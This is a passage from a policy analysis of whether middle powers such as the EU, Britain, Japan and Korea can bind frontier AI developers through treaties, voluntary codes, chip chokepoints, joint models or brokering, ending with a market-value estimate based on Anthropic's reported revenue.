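No EU country has signed the convention in its own name, probably because the proposed decision in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) would approve it on behalf of the whole Union. The three ratifications needed from Council of Europe members will therefore most likely come from the 15 signatories outside the EU, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino have also signed and could bring the convention into force by themselves, though their markets are too small to matter to developers.

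The United States signed the convention under President Biden, but ratification looks unlikely while President Trump is in office because he rejects global AI rules. Canada and Japan could ratify it whenever their domestic procedures allow, and Australia can still sign because it helped draft the text.

Brazil and South Korea are in a weaker position. Because they did not take part in the drafting, they can join only once the convention is in force, and only if they are invited and every existing party agrees. The same conditions apply to many likely coalition members, even though the convention is meant to spread worldwide. Schwab and colleagues point out that no country from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia helped write the text. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

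Only three signatories have declared how they will treat companies. Norway and the EU will apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures." If Norway and Ukraine both became parties, the same developer could face legal duties in Norway and voluntary guidelines in Ukraine, and both governments would be fully complying with the convention.

### One duty from the treaty to a developer

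The duty to test a system before its first use shows the convention's scope. Suppose OpenAI is about to release a new frontier model in Europe.

Under Article 16, each party must require testing "where appropriate." The EU declared in May 2026 that it would carry out this and other obligations toward companies through the AI Act. That law requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI therefore has a legal duty to test, which is the first level of binding. The European Commission enforces that duty, which is the second level.

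Both levels come from the AI Act, though. The EU adopted the Act before the convention opened for signature, and OpenAI would have the same duty if the convention had never existed. The convention itself does not reach level one, because it is not in force and, even if it were, would place duties only on governments.

The convention could make EU law harder to weaken. Agreements that the EU concludes rank above its ordinary legislation, so a court could in principle strike down an amendment to the AI Act that breached the convention. But a breach would be hard to prove because the convention uses loose wording such as "where appropriate."

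Britain has signed the convention but not ratified it, has not declared how it would treat companies, and has no law requiring developers to test their models. If it ratified and chose voluntary measures, it could cite its AI Security Institute's cooperation with developers as one of them. OpenAI would have no new legal duty, although it may well let the institute test its model anyway.

### The Hiroshima Process

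The other main set of shared norms addresses developers directly. The Hiroshima Process began under Japan's G7 presidency in 2023, and that October the G7 governments agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. In the code, the governments ask developers to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, report publicly on its capabilities and limits, share information about incidents and protect the model from theft. According to Schwab and colleagues, the code was the first multilateral instrument to define its scope by what AI systems can do, covering "the most advanced AI systems." Sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions belong to the Hiroshima Process's group of supporting countries.

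Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code. Any organization that develops advanced AI can fill in a questionnaire with seven parts:

- how it identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages them and secures its systems
- what it publishes about its models
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it labels AI-generated content
- what safety research it funds
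- how it contributes to wider social goals

The organizations answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. Twenty organizations took part in the first round in April 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several large Japanese companies. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers did not take part.

A company that does not report pays no fine and loses no market access, and people can notice its absence only by comparing the list of reports with a list of developers. A company that reports something false runs slightly more risk, because consumer-protection authorities in many countries can act against misleading public statements.

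The questionnaire still has some value because competitors get the same questions, so a regulator or journalist can see which of them describe outside testing and which avoid the subject. Brookings treats the framework as an "anchor" for other risk-management tools and as a "hook" that can connect to the AI Act's transparency rules. The drafters of the Council of Europe convention also took the Hiroshima code into account, among other documents. A government that chose voluntary measures under that convention could plausibly cite the code as one of them, but it would then be relying on a questionnaire that companies are free to ignore.

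### Whether norms bind only the willing

One objection to shared norms is that, without sanctions, they bind only those who already want to comply. Chatham House makes a similar argument, warning that recent efforts, from legislation to non-binding codes, risk documenting current reality instead of shaping it. The Hiroshima reports fit that description fairly well, since a company can complete the questionnaire without changing anything it does. Governments have also left many of their own norms non-binding. Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues recorded are in binding law.

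Voluntary arrangements also tend to attract companies that already have good relations with regulators. In October 2026 Microsoft, which had already answered the Hiroshima questionnaire, signed an agreement with the Council of Europe (2026) to cooperate on promoting human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The agreement puts no pressure on a developer that prefers not to take part.

One reply is that companies' willingness to comply can change. Motorola stopped making components for mines after campaigners named it in a report, and California's legislators made a voluntary practice mandatory even for developers that had never promised anything. Buyers and insurers can apply similar pressure without legislation by refusing to deal with a developer that cannot produce the usual documents. This argument is convincing for steps that are easy for a developer, such as publishing a policy or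 reporting an incident, but much less so for delaying a profitable model or leaving a dangerous capability out of one. The mine ban held up badly once governments thought compliance was burdensome, and a developer in a close race has a similar reason to stop complying.

The better reply is that shared norms could help governments coordinate after a crisis. Chatham House itself expects that rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from inaction grows too great, perhaps after cascading AI failures freeze financial markets or a model turns out to be less under human control than assumed. As Schwab and colleagues summarize its argument, governments could coordinate after such a crisis only where they had existing institutions to build on. Shared definitions, incident forms and a regular meeting of governments would then be worth having even if they had not been binding before the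 crisis. The Council of Europe convention provides for such a meeting, the Conference of the Parties, but it cannot convene until four more signatories ratify.

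## The case that outside regulators cannot bind frontier developers

Skeptics accept that outside governments can write rules for frontier developers, and that developers will comply with the easy ones. They doubt that any outside government, alone or with others, could enforce a rule that a developer found burdensome.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has made the fullest version of this case. He posted it on his blog, *Threading the Needle*, on January 22, 2026, two days after Carney's speech in Davos, and addressed it to AI safety campaigners. He argues that they have treated middle powers mainly as a way to influence American and Chinese developers, and that this approach no longer works.

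### Rules that few politicians were watching

Leicht argues that a government's first attempt to change foreign companies through its consumer market is the most likely to work. In his account, mid-level officials negotiate the rules while senior politicians pay little attention. Companies then hire compliance staff and rebuild their systems, and by the time serious opposition forms, the rules are hard to undo. His example is the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which took effect in 2018. According to the Brussels Times article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, many multinationals came to apply GDPR-style standards everywhere.

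Each later attempt at outside regulation meets opposition sooner. Heads of government now think AI is too important to leave to mid-level officials, and the US government watches which foreign authorities try to direct American technology companies. Leicht doesn't expect a Democratic president to be much more welcoming. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also finds the Brussels effect less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media.

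The GDPR did attract political attention, though. American technology companies lobbied hard against it, and members of the European Parliament proposed almost 4,000 amendments. American presidents paid it less attention than politicians in general did.

Public attention can also create demand for rules. Since Leicht wrote, Australia has announced mandatory safeguards, two months after it disclosed the breach of the Medicare-linked data portal. In Britain, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm, and Burnham told Parliament that AI had reached a tipping point, as Constantin reported in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (2026). So a government may now face political consequences for leaving developers alone as well as for regulating them. Leicht is probably right that no one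 can adopt strict rules without Washington noticing anymore, so a coalition would have to make a successful public case for them.

### Calling in Washington

The most serious part of Leicht's argument concerns enforcement. If a European rule becomes too annoying, he writes, a developer can quickly enlist the American administration and use its own economic weight to avoid it. Defending an American company against a foreign regulator is an easy win in domestic politics, and Washington can retaliate over matters unrelated to AI. European officials could therefore decide not to pursue a sound legal case.

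Leicht's prediction is about the first rule that costs a developer a great deal, so if he is right, developers' compliance today proves little. The EU's transparency rules cost a large developer fairly little, partly because California's frontier-model law already requires some of the same disclosures. Leicht doubts that the European rules added enough to justify the effort campaigners put into them.

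One reply is that the safety duties on developers have survived. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment and credit scoring. Perugini, in *Europe's regulatory double bind*, considers this retreat as damaging to Europe's regulatory sovereignty as enforcement would be. But the EU has kept the duties for general-purpose models, and Leicht himself says the AI Act's weaknesses apply least to these duties. Developers can show they comply with the Act by signing the EU's Code of Practice, a set of guidelines, and Leicht calls its safety chapter a very effective tool.

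Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that developers who refuse to sign the code are still bound by the EU's AI Act and must show compliance in some other way. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, adds that a foreign developer placing a model on the European market must appoint a representative in the EU. It thinks existing law already mostly covers frontier models and that the main gap is open-weight models, which people can copy and pass on without any representative to answer for them.

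These replies show that the duties exist and apply to foreign companies, which is level one and part of level two, but they don't refute Leicht's prediction. That would require the European Commission to impose a large fine or restrict a valuable model, and to stand by its decision after Washington objected.

### The cost to safety advocates

Leicht also thinks that campaigns to steer AI development from abroad have backfired. In the United States, opponents can dismiss a safety proposal as "European-style," and advocates have to deny that they are importing foreign rules. By announcing that they wanted foreign laws and treaties to constrain American companies, campaigners made such treaties harder to get. They also ask their own governments to spend scarce influence in Washington on a benefit for the whole world. According to Leicht, many have also hesitated to support European data centers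 and frontier models because these might add another competitor to the AI race. Governments that want economic growth then stop listening to them on other questions.

Leicht's extreme case is a paper by Conjecture and ControlAI, two organizations that campaign on the risks of advanced AI. The paper describes a plan in which middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure to win safety concessions from the United States. Leicht praises the paper for being honest about what real leverage would take, but he thinks the plan would be impossible to win support for and likely to offend governments on both sides.

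Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* offers some evidence against the claim about American opinion. It reports that polls suggest public support in the United States for the EU's AI Act and for similar American laws. The European label may therefore do more harm with the Trump administration than with voters, though the administration matters most for enforcement in the next few years.

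The credibility argument is also narrower than the enforcement argument. It gives campaigners a reason to work on something else, but the Commission's legal powers over OpenAI don't depend on whether safety advocates are popular in Washington.

### The British government's version

On December 6, 2026, the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that regulating frontier AI was "not something any one country could pass a law for." He reasoned that the most advanced models come from the United States and, after a delay, from China, so a British law that cut off the country's access to them would be counterproductive (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). Reynolds acknowledged the public demand for action on AI safety, but said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).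 He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Britain relies instead on sector-based oversight (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*), in which the regulators of fields such as finance and medicine supervise AI within their own areas.

British businesses could lose access to commercial models. Constantin, citing the Guardian, writes that officials fear a new regulator would lead American developers to end the early access that the AI Security Institute uses to test their tools. The institute recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. Developers cooperate with the institute voluntarily, so one that resented a new regulator could stop.

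Reynolds's words can support either side of the argument about coalitions. Supporters of pooling argue that if one country can't pass such a law, several acting together perhaps could. But if regulation leads to the loss of the best models, a coalition might only ensure that all its members lose them.

Which reading is right depends mostly on who would cut off access. A company would think first of its lost sales, but the American government, which ordered the June cut-off, may care much less about them. Reynolds did not say which of the two he feared. He did say that much of the AI race was about competition between the United States and China, and that having rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. This fits the government's preference for a G20 agreement that includes both powers.

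The EU's experience is mildly reassuring about commercial access, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell there more than a year after its duties on general-purpose models took effect. It is less reassuring about early access. Britain's institute published its tests of Mythos within six days of Anthropic's announcement, while EU institutions were left out. But CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* argues that Europe needs a secure laboratory that can evaluate such models, and that relaxing its rules would not create one. If early access depends on expertise, a British testing law might put that access at less risk than officials fear.

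Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic’s Mythos* proposes combining British testing with European enforcement. Britain could then keep its friendly relations with developers and leave penalties to the EU. Those relations might not last, because a developer would have less reason to show Britain's testing institute an unreleased model if the institute's findings could lead to a European fine.

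The Labour politician Liam Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne is legally right, but Reynolds objected to what Britain would lose by setting them.

### When the largest economies disagree

A theory from international relations gives the skeptics broader support. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Daniel Drezner argued that great powers still write the world's economic rules. He defined a great power as a jurisdiction whose market is large enough for it to make rules instead of taking them from others. Only the United States and the EU then qualified. In a 2007 essay for Cato Unbound, he called agreement between great powers "a necessary and sufficient condition" for effective global governance.

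Drezner starts from a bargaining problem. Governments gain from having the same rule, but each wants the common rule to resemble its own, because changing its own is expensive. The government with the largest market has an advantage, because companies tend to adopt its rule. If the change would cost a great power more than a common rule is worth to it, there is no agreement. The outcome also depends on the other states:

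| Do the great powers agree? | What do other states want? | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Much the same | Harmonized standards | Technical protocols for the internet |
| Yes | Something different | Club standards, which a small group sets and presses on the rest | Rules against money laundering |
| No | Much the same as one of the great powers | Rival standards | Genetically modified food |
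| No | Something different from any great power | Sham standards | Control of online content |

Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007) describes sham standards as "so loose and ambiguous that they have no real effect." The Council of Europe's AI convention comes close to this because it treats private companies so loosely. That treatment was a concession to the United States, of the kind Drezner's theory would predict.

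In *Why Global Platform Governance is a Sham*, Drezner (2022) later added China to the great powers and predicted that global agreements on online platforms would be few, unenforced and mostly ignored. He also noted that large technology companies pay far better than governments, so they employ more of the experts in any negotiation. This description fits frontier AI at least as well, since governments have few testers and Washington and Beijing have no agreement.

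The EU is a great power in Drezner's sense even without partners. Adding Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Brazil and Australia would create a larger market, but the coalition would still lack agreement with the United States and China. Drezner's theory therefore predicts rival standards at best for a coalition that includes the EU.

Rival standards can still bind companies. The EU has restricted genetically modified crops for decades despite American opposition, and it kept most of its system after the United States won a case at the World Trade Organization in 2006. American exporters follow European rules for what they sell in Europe and American rules at home. A coalition could similarly bind AI developers without a global agreement, though developers might change only the products they offer in its member countries.

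The comparison with modified crops overstates the coalition's power in one respect, because European farmers and shoppers could easily do without those crops, while European companies have few substitutes for the best American models. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, argue that the gap between Europe's authority to make rules and its material capacity will decide its place in the world. Drezner's theory measures power mainly by market size, so it probably overstates the EU's strength against a seller whose product European businesses can't replace.

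### Governing use instead of development

Leicht wants middle powers to govern deployment, the stage at which people and companies use a finished model, and to build resilience against misuse. He expects criminals to find people in rich middle powers attractive targets for blackmail, exploitation and terrorism, especially where governments have been slow to prepare. The United States might respond to such attacks by regulating the models, but he thinks the EU can't do that and would have to pay for better defenses. He would speed up defensive technology so that it is ready before the dangers it counters spread, and tie this work to European rearmament.

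Leicht's plan also depends on middle powers having access to the models. In a mid-2026 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, he proposed that governments trade data centers for that access. A country that could build about a gigawatt of capacity within one or two years would ask the developer to guarantee it the same commercial models that American customers get. If Washington later tried to restrict exports, the developer would have a reason to lobby against the restriction. The plan would therefore use developers' influence in Washington, which Leicht considers fatal to foreign regulation, to help the middle powers.

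Regulators still need information from developers to govern deployment. CEPA notes that European institutions can't help companies fix software flaws without knowing which ones frontier models are finding. Developers may share this information voluntarily, but they can stop, so a legal duty to report incidents and test results would be more dependable. Some dangers, especially those from open-weight models, are also much easier to deal with before release.

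Leicht says that the two approaches compete for the same people, money and credibility. That argument is convincing for a small campaign group, but a government can pay for cyber defense and enforce safety duties at the same time. A quarrel with Washington over the duties could still put the access deals at risk.

He writes that middle powers might again affect how companies build AI, and form a third center of power, if they became economically and strategically strong. In the interview he added that this could make AI safer, because a single volatile actor is more likely to make a disastrous decision than several that can restrain each other. He estimated that a joint frontier model built by the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan would cost around $500 billion over four years, but he does not expect them to build one. If they did, they would have their own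 frontier developer to regulate directly.

CERRE agrees that middle powers are "structurally constrained," because a few mostly foreign companies hold so much power in AI. But it recommends that the EU start building a common model with these countries now, whereas Leicht wants them to pursue their national interests first. Leicht's order seems safer for duties that would provoke Washington. Shared testing and incident reporting carry less political risk and would also help with the resilience he wants, so there is much less reason to delay them.

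## The case for leverage other than market access

Some analysts think that middle powers have better assets to pool than access to their markets. Their companies make parts that every advanced chip depends on, many leading AI researchers come from these countries, and a few of them can talk to both Washington and Beijing. Middle powers could use these assets to help enforce common rules for developers or to pursue aims that have little to do with rules.

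### Withholding chips and chipmaking machines

Frontier developers buy huge numbers of new processors every year, and a handful of suppliers in middle powers contribute to nearly all of them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss gather the light in these machines (quoted in Farrell 2026, *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*). Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, made roughly four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025. Japanese companies make most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern of the circuits.

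The threat to withhold these products is strong because nobody could replace ASML for many years. Withholding them would also affect a developer that had already left every member's market, which a market-access condition can't do. The developer could keep using its existing data centers but would struggle to expand them.

China has shown that this kind of threat can change US policy. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare-earth metals, which many high-tech and weapons manufacturers need. Within three weeks the two governments agreed on a truce in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. But China could withstand American retaliation much better than the Netherlands.

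According to Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, how much such leverage would matter depends on how fast the best models improve and on the "frontier premium," the gap between those models and open-source or other cheap alternatives. They combine the two variables into four scenarios, called "Chokepoint World," "Tiered Access," "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage."

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap between the best models and cheap ones is large. Developers have learned to guard their research and to block distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The United States then has the means and the motive to ration access, as it did briefly in June 2026. A middle power with an important place in the supply chain could make Washington reluctant to cut it off. It would need this protection less if cheap models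 were almost as good as the best ones.

This argument for using chokepoints to secure access to AI doesn't automatically extend to regulating AI. A government that threatens to withhold memory chips unless its companies keep their access to American models could also demand safety tests, but every extra demand gives Washington another reason to refuse. Few governments control such a chokepoint, and building one takes decades. Winter-Levy's example is Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. Canada, Brazil and Australia have nothing comparable in chipmaking, so they would share the benefits of a threat while the Dutch, Koreans and Japanese took most of the risk.

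Middle powers have easier ways to discourage AI developers from cutting off their access. Forethought, a research group, suggests that these countries use frontier AI heavily, so that developers would lose more by cutting them off, and buy shares in the companies once they go public. But heavy use would also make losing access more harmful to a middle power, which could weaken its bargaining position as a regulator.

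### The proposal to stop superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI want middle powers to use their economic leverage to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Their reasoning starts from an earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which argues that once AI has automated the main steps of AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve it fastest, so its lead will keep growing until no one can resist it. A middle power could ally itself with the likely winner and hope to keep its sovereignty, but the two organizations call this the "Vassal's Wager" and think it safer to keep anyone from winning.

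Members of the proposed agreement would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from countries outside it. If a country continued dangerous research, the members would move together from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. They would agree on the triggers in advance so that other countries would know what to expect and no single member would face all the retaliation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense.

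The members would also need to know who was breaking the rules. The proposal relies on a separate verification system for this, such as the one in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. States would gather large clusters of AI chips in monitored places, track the chip supply chain and let others verify what the chips are used for. Miotti (2026), the founder of ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that this is feasible because the supply chain is narrow and satellites can see large data centers. He expects the opportunity to close within years as algorithms improve and chips become smaller. His essay calls on the United States to ban superintelligence at home and work with others on a treaty, while the joint proposal assumes no such help at the start.

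The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and Australia together have more than a quarter of the output but only about 12 percent of the people. To reach the population threshold, they would need India or several other populous countries, most of which have no chokepoint to contribute and would give up some of the economic benefits of AI.

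### Why carrying out the threat would hurt

Leicht calls the use of leverage over the chip supply chain "economically suicidal." The Dutch company ASML sells its most advanced machines mainly to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea. To deprive OpenAI of processors, the Dutch government would have to stop ASML from supplying the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes almost all of them. European data centers need the same processors. If South Korea withheld its memory chips, it would give up sales in an industry that brings in more than a fifth of its export earnings.

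The United States could also retaliate through the same supply chain. ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego, so Washington could stop production of the machines the Dutch were threatening to withhold. Washington already has a good deal of influence over where ASML's machines are sold. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has blocked sales of the most advanced ones to China since 2019, and *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) warns that ASML could face renewed pressure to cut its remaining sales there.

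Even a successful threat encourages its target to find other suppliers. In 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labor, Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korea responded by building up its own industry, as Liu (2026) notes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. Korean factories kept running, and Japanese producers of one of the chemicals, hydrogen fluoride, lost much of their Korean business. The case is weaker evidence about ASML than about Japan's materials, because South Korea could not have replaced a lithography machine as easily. Farrell argues more broadly that when every country tries to exploit its chokepoints, all of them become less secure.

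Chokepoints are also a clumsy way to enforce rules. Nvidia sells processors to developers that comply with the EU's AI Act and to those that don't, so a halt in South Korean memory exports would punish both. South Korea could instead sell memory on the condition that Nvidia not supply a particular developer, much as American export rules attach conditions to goods made abroad. This would make a common safety rule enforceable even against a developer with no sales in the coalition. But no government would risk its largest industry over a minor violation such as a late incident report. The threat is much better suited to a demand as large as a ban on superintelligence, and such a ban would replace most of the rules that middle powers are now writing.

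### Building models together

If middle powers trained a frontier model of their own, they would depend less on both American companies and the American government. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that a country that adopts American or Chinese AI becomes dependent on a state that can restrict the service or withhold the best models, while a country that holds back falls behind economically and militarily. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by Oxford's Martin School, they propose that "bridge powers" pool computing power, specialized data and the expensive early stages of training. These countries would then concentrate on research that doesn't require matching American spending, and on reliable systems for industries that can't risk errors.

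The blueprint puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing power at 5 percent, which leaves about another 5 percent for all other countries except the United States and China. If the project pooled all the computing power outside those two countries, it would have less than a seventh of what the United States has. This might still be enough for one model, since developers divide their computing power among many models and customers. Abecassis and colleagues think that pooled capacity would probably be enough for the next few years, but that keeping up would take much more investment.

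They also find that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The figure includes people who left for California long ago, so it shows whom a joint project could try to recruit but is weak evidence of who would come. The blueprint proposes attracting them with "an inspiring vision" and enough resources.

Brookings proposes a more modest arrangement called modular sovereignty. Countries would share large training runs, computing infrastructure, testing and some data, but each would decide how to use the results. They would focus on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers care about who controls the supplier as well as price. Governments would commit to buying from the shared effort, and this steady demand would make it easier to finance.

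The possible partners already have some AI capacity of their own. By the South Korean government's count, the country produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. In Japan, 44 companies and organizations have invested in Noetra, which is developing models for robots and industry. But Noetra plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so the US government could interfere with its supply of chips. China is also a formidable competitor in this field, having installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

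The main weakness is a lack of money. Brookings estimates that even its narrower plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. Leicht's figure for a joint frontier model is $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, which is less than a fifth of what five American companies together may spend in 2026. Europe's governments also compete for the data centers and jobs, and their public commitment to large AI facilities has fallen since early 2025.

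The blueprint cites two precedents, the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. CERN never had to keep pace with a commercial rival. Airbus had to compete with Boeing, but it began in 1970 and didn't deliver more planes than Boeing until 2003, and its government loans led to a 17-year trade dispute with the United States. A closer precedent may be EuroHPC, through which European governments jointly buy and run supercomputers. *Programmable Sovereignty* uses it as an example of countries combining their strengths. EuroHPC's largest machine, in Germany, runs on Nvidia processors.

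Brookings writes that "regulation without independent capability is dependence management." Members could inspect a joint developer's training runs and decide when it released a model, but this wouldn't bind OpenAI or Google. The indirect effect might matter more. Reynolds fears the loss of American models, and that loss would be easier to bear if members had a substitute good enough for banks and hospitals to carry on, even if it didn't match the best model.

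Governments with a developer of their own may also become less willing to regulate. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, partly out of concern for the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. A joint developer could give every member of a coalition the same motive.

### Brokering between Washington and Beijing

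The United States and China might each accept limits on frontier AI if inspectors from a third country could confirm that the other was obeying them. *Brokerage in the Black Box* compares the task to drug regulation. Regulators use trials and later monitoring to judge medicines, often without fully understanding how the drugs work. An AI inspector could similarly check chips, records and test results without being able to explain how the model works.

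Middle powers tried to use technical help as leverage over nuclear testing. In 1986 the leaders of six countries, including India, Mexico and Sweden, offered inspectors to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet tests. The Soviet Union was receptive, but President Reagan wanted to continue testing and declined. Meanwhile, an international group of experts that Sweden had proposed in 1976 was working out how to detect underground explosions with seismic stations. Once the United States was willing to stop testing, the group's work became the basis of the monitoring system for the 1996 test-ban treaty.

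Similar preparation for AI has begun on a small scale. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million in grants in 2026 for work on what middle powers can do, including as independent evaluators and neutral verifiers. It points to the Singapore Consensus, a set of safety research priorities that Singapore drew up with researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere. The US and Chinese governments have made no commitments under it.

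Britain hopes to achieve more through its G20 presidency in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presented the country as an honest broker in September. The AI Security Institute, which other governments want to learn from, is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Prime Minister's Office says the latest budget includes another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defense. Britain already planned to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security before Burnham's initiative, Reuters reported in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

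Britain has the technical reputation a broker needs, but Beijing has little reason to consider it neutral because Britain is one of Washington's closest intelligence partners. Singapore or Switzerland might be more acceptable as an inspector.

Inspectors would also need a reliable way to measure safety. The AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Inspectors could count chips or confirm that a developer had run an agreed test, but they could not yet certify that a much more capable model would remain under human control, the central aim of Burnham's Manchester Compact.

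The politics of the G20 are also unpromising. At a ministerial meeting in September 2026, under the American presidency, all members endorsed a declaration in line with Washington's opposition to new AI regulators. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* argues that the United States and China both benefit from weak outside constraints on their companies. This suggests the two can agree, but on roughly the opposite of what Burnham wants. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarizing Politico's reporting, adds that internal disagreements and a tight timetable stand in his way.

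Britain could try to go ahead without Washington. In 2025 the G20 adopted its Johannesburg declaration without American support, although the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* notes that such declarations are nonbinding and often aspirational. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) urges Britain to advance cooperation among middle powers, which increasingly see the need for it. In Krasodomski's view, the G20 plan requires the United States and China, but Britain could still agree on a text with other middle powers first and then take it to the G20. Britain would probably have to remove the strictest parts to win over Washington, and the middle powers would then have to decide whether to keep those parts for themselves.

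A crisis could change what Washington and Beijing are willing to accept. Chatham House (2026) observes that governments have usually created lasting international rules after a disaster, as they did after Chernobyl and the financial crisis of 2007–08. After the financial crisis, Britain hosted the April 2009 G20 summit that set up the Financial Stability Board. The board can't compel any bank to act, but national regulators, including American ones, turn many of its recommendations into binding rules.

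A Manchester Compact would need the same help from national law. If brokerage persuaded the United States and China to regulate their own developers, their rules would largely replace a coalition's and would be stronger, because those governments can act before a model exists. If brokerage failed, the institute's standards could still give middle powers a common set of tests to write into their laws. Britain would be in a weak position to ask other countries to do this while its own government opposed making testing a legal requirement.

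## Whether the combined market outweighs the cost of complying

Until recently, outsiders could only guess whether a coalition's markets were worth more to a developer than the cost of complying with its rules. They can now make a rough estimate using the detailed accounts Anthropic published in October and November 2026 because it plans to go public.

### A developer's three options

A developer that faces a common rule can leave the members' markets, comply in those markets only, or comply everywhere. Five yearly amounts determine which of these pays best:

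- *P*: the profit it would give up by leaving the members' markets, before any cost of compliance
- *F*: the fixed cost of complying, such as staff, tests and reports
- *D*: the profit it loses in the members' markets because the rule delays its models there
- *V*: the cost of keeping a separate version, or a separate release schedule, for the members
- *X*: the cost of extending compliance to the rest of the world, including sales lost there through delay

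A developer that leaves the members' markets earns nothing from them. If it complies only in those markets, it earns *P* − *F* − *D* − *V*, and if it complies everywhere, it earns *P* − *F* − *D* − *X*. It therefore stays if *P* is greater than *F* + *D* plus the smaller of *V* and *X*. A developer that stays complies everywhere only when *V* is greater than *X*, that is, when two versions cost more than one.

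With uniform rules, each new member raises *P* and leaves *F* and *V* about the same. Each new member also raises *D*, so a larger coalition does not make a delay in its own markets easier to bear.

### What the members' markets are worth

Anthropic's revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025 and $11.555 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Growth slowed in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), but revenue still reached $17 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion. OpenAI expected to exceed $40 billion a year (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*), though the two companies count some sales through cloud partners differently.

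About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a brief item on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. If that share still holds, foreign customers now pay Anthropic between $22 billion and $23 billion a year. Anthropic does not sell its models in China, and the remaining foreign countries produce about 57 percent of world output. If sales there are proportional to output, each percent of world output brings in just under $400 million a year.

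Not all of that revenue is profit. Computing took 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter and 58 percent in the third. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research firm's profile of the company, notes that this includes spending on things other than serving customers, so leaving a market would save less than the full amount. Subtracting all computing spending leaves between $165 million and $205 million for each percent of world output. The table below uses $200 million. Its output shares are rounded from the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025, and its profit figures are illustrative.

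| Member | Share of world output | Illustrative yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 18.0% | $3.6 billion |
| Japan | 3.7% | $740 million |
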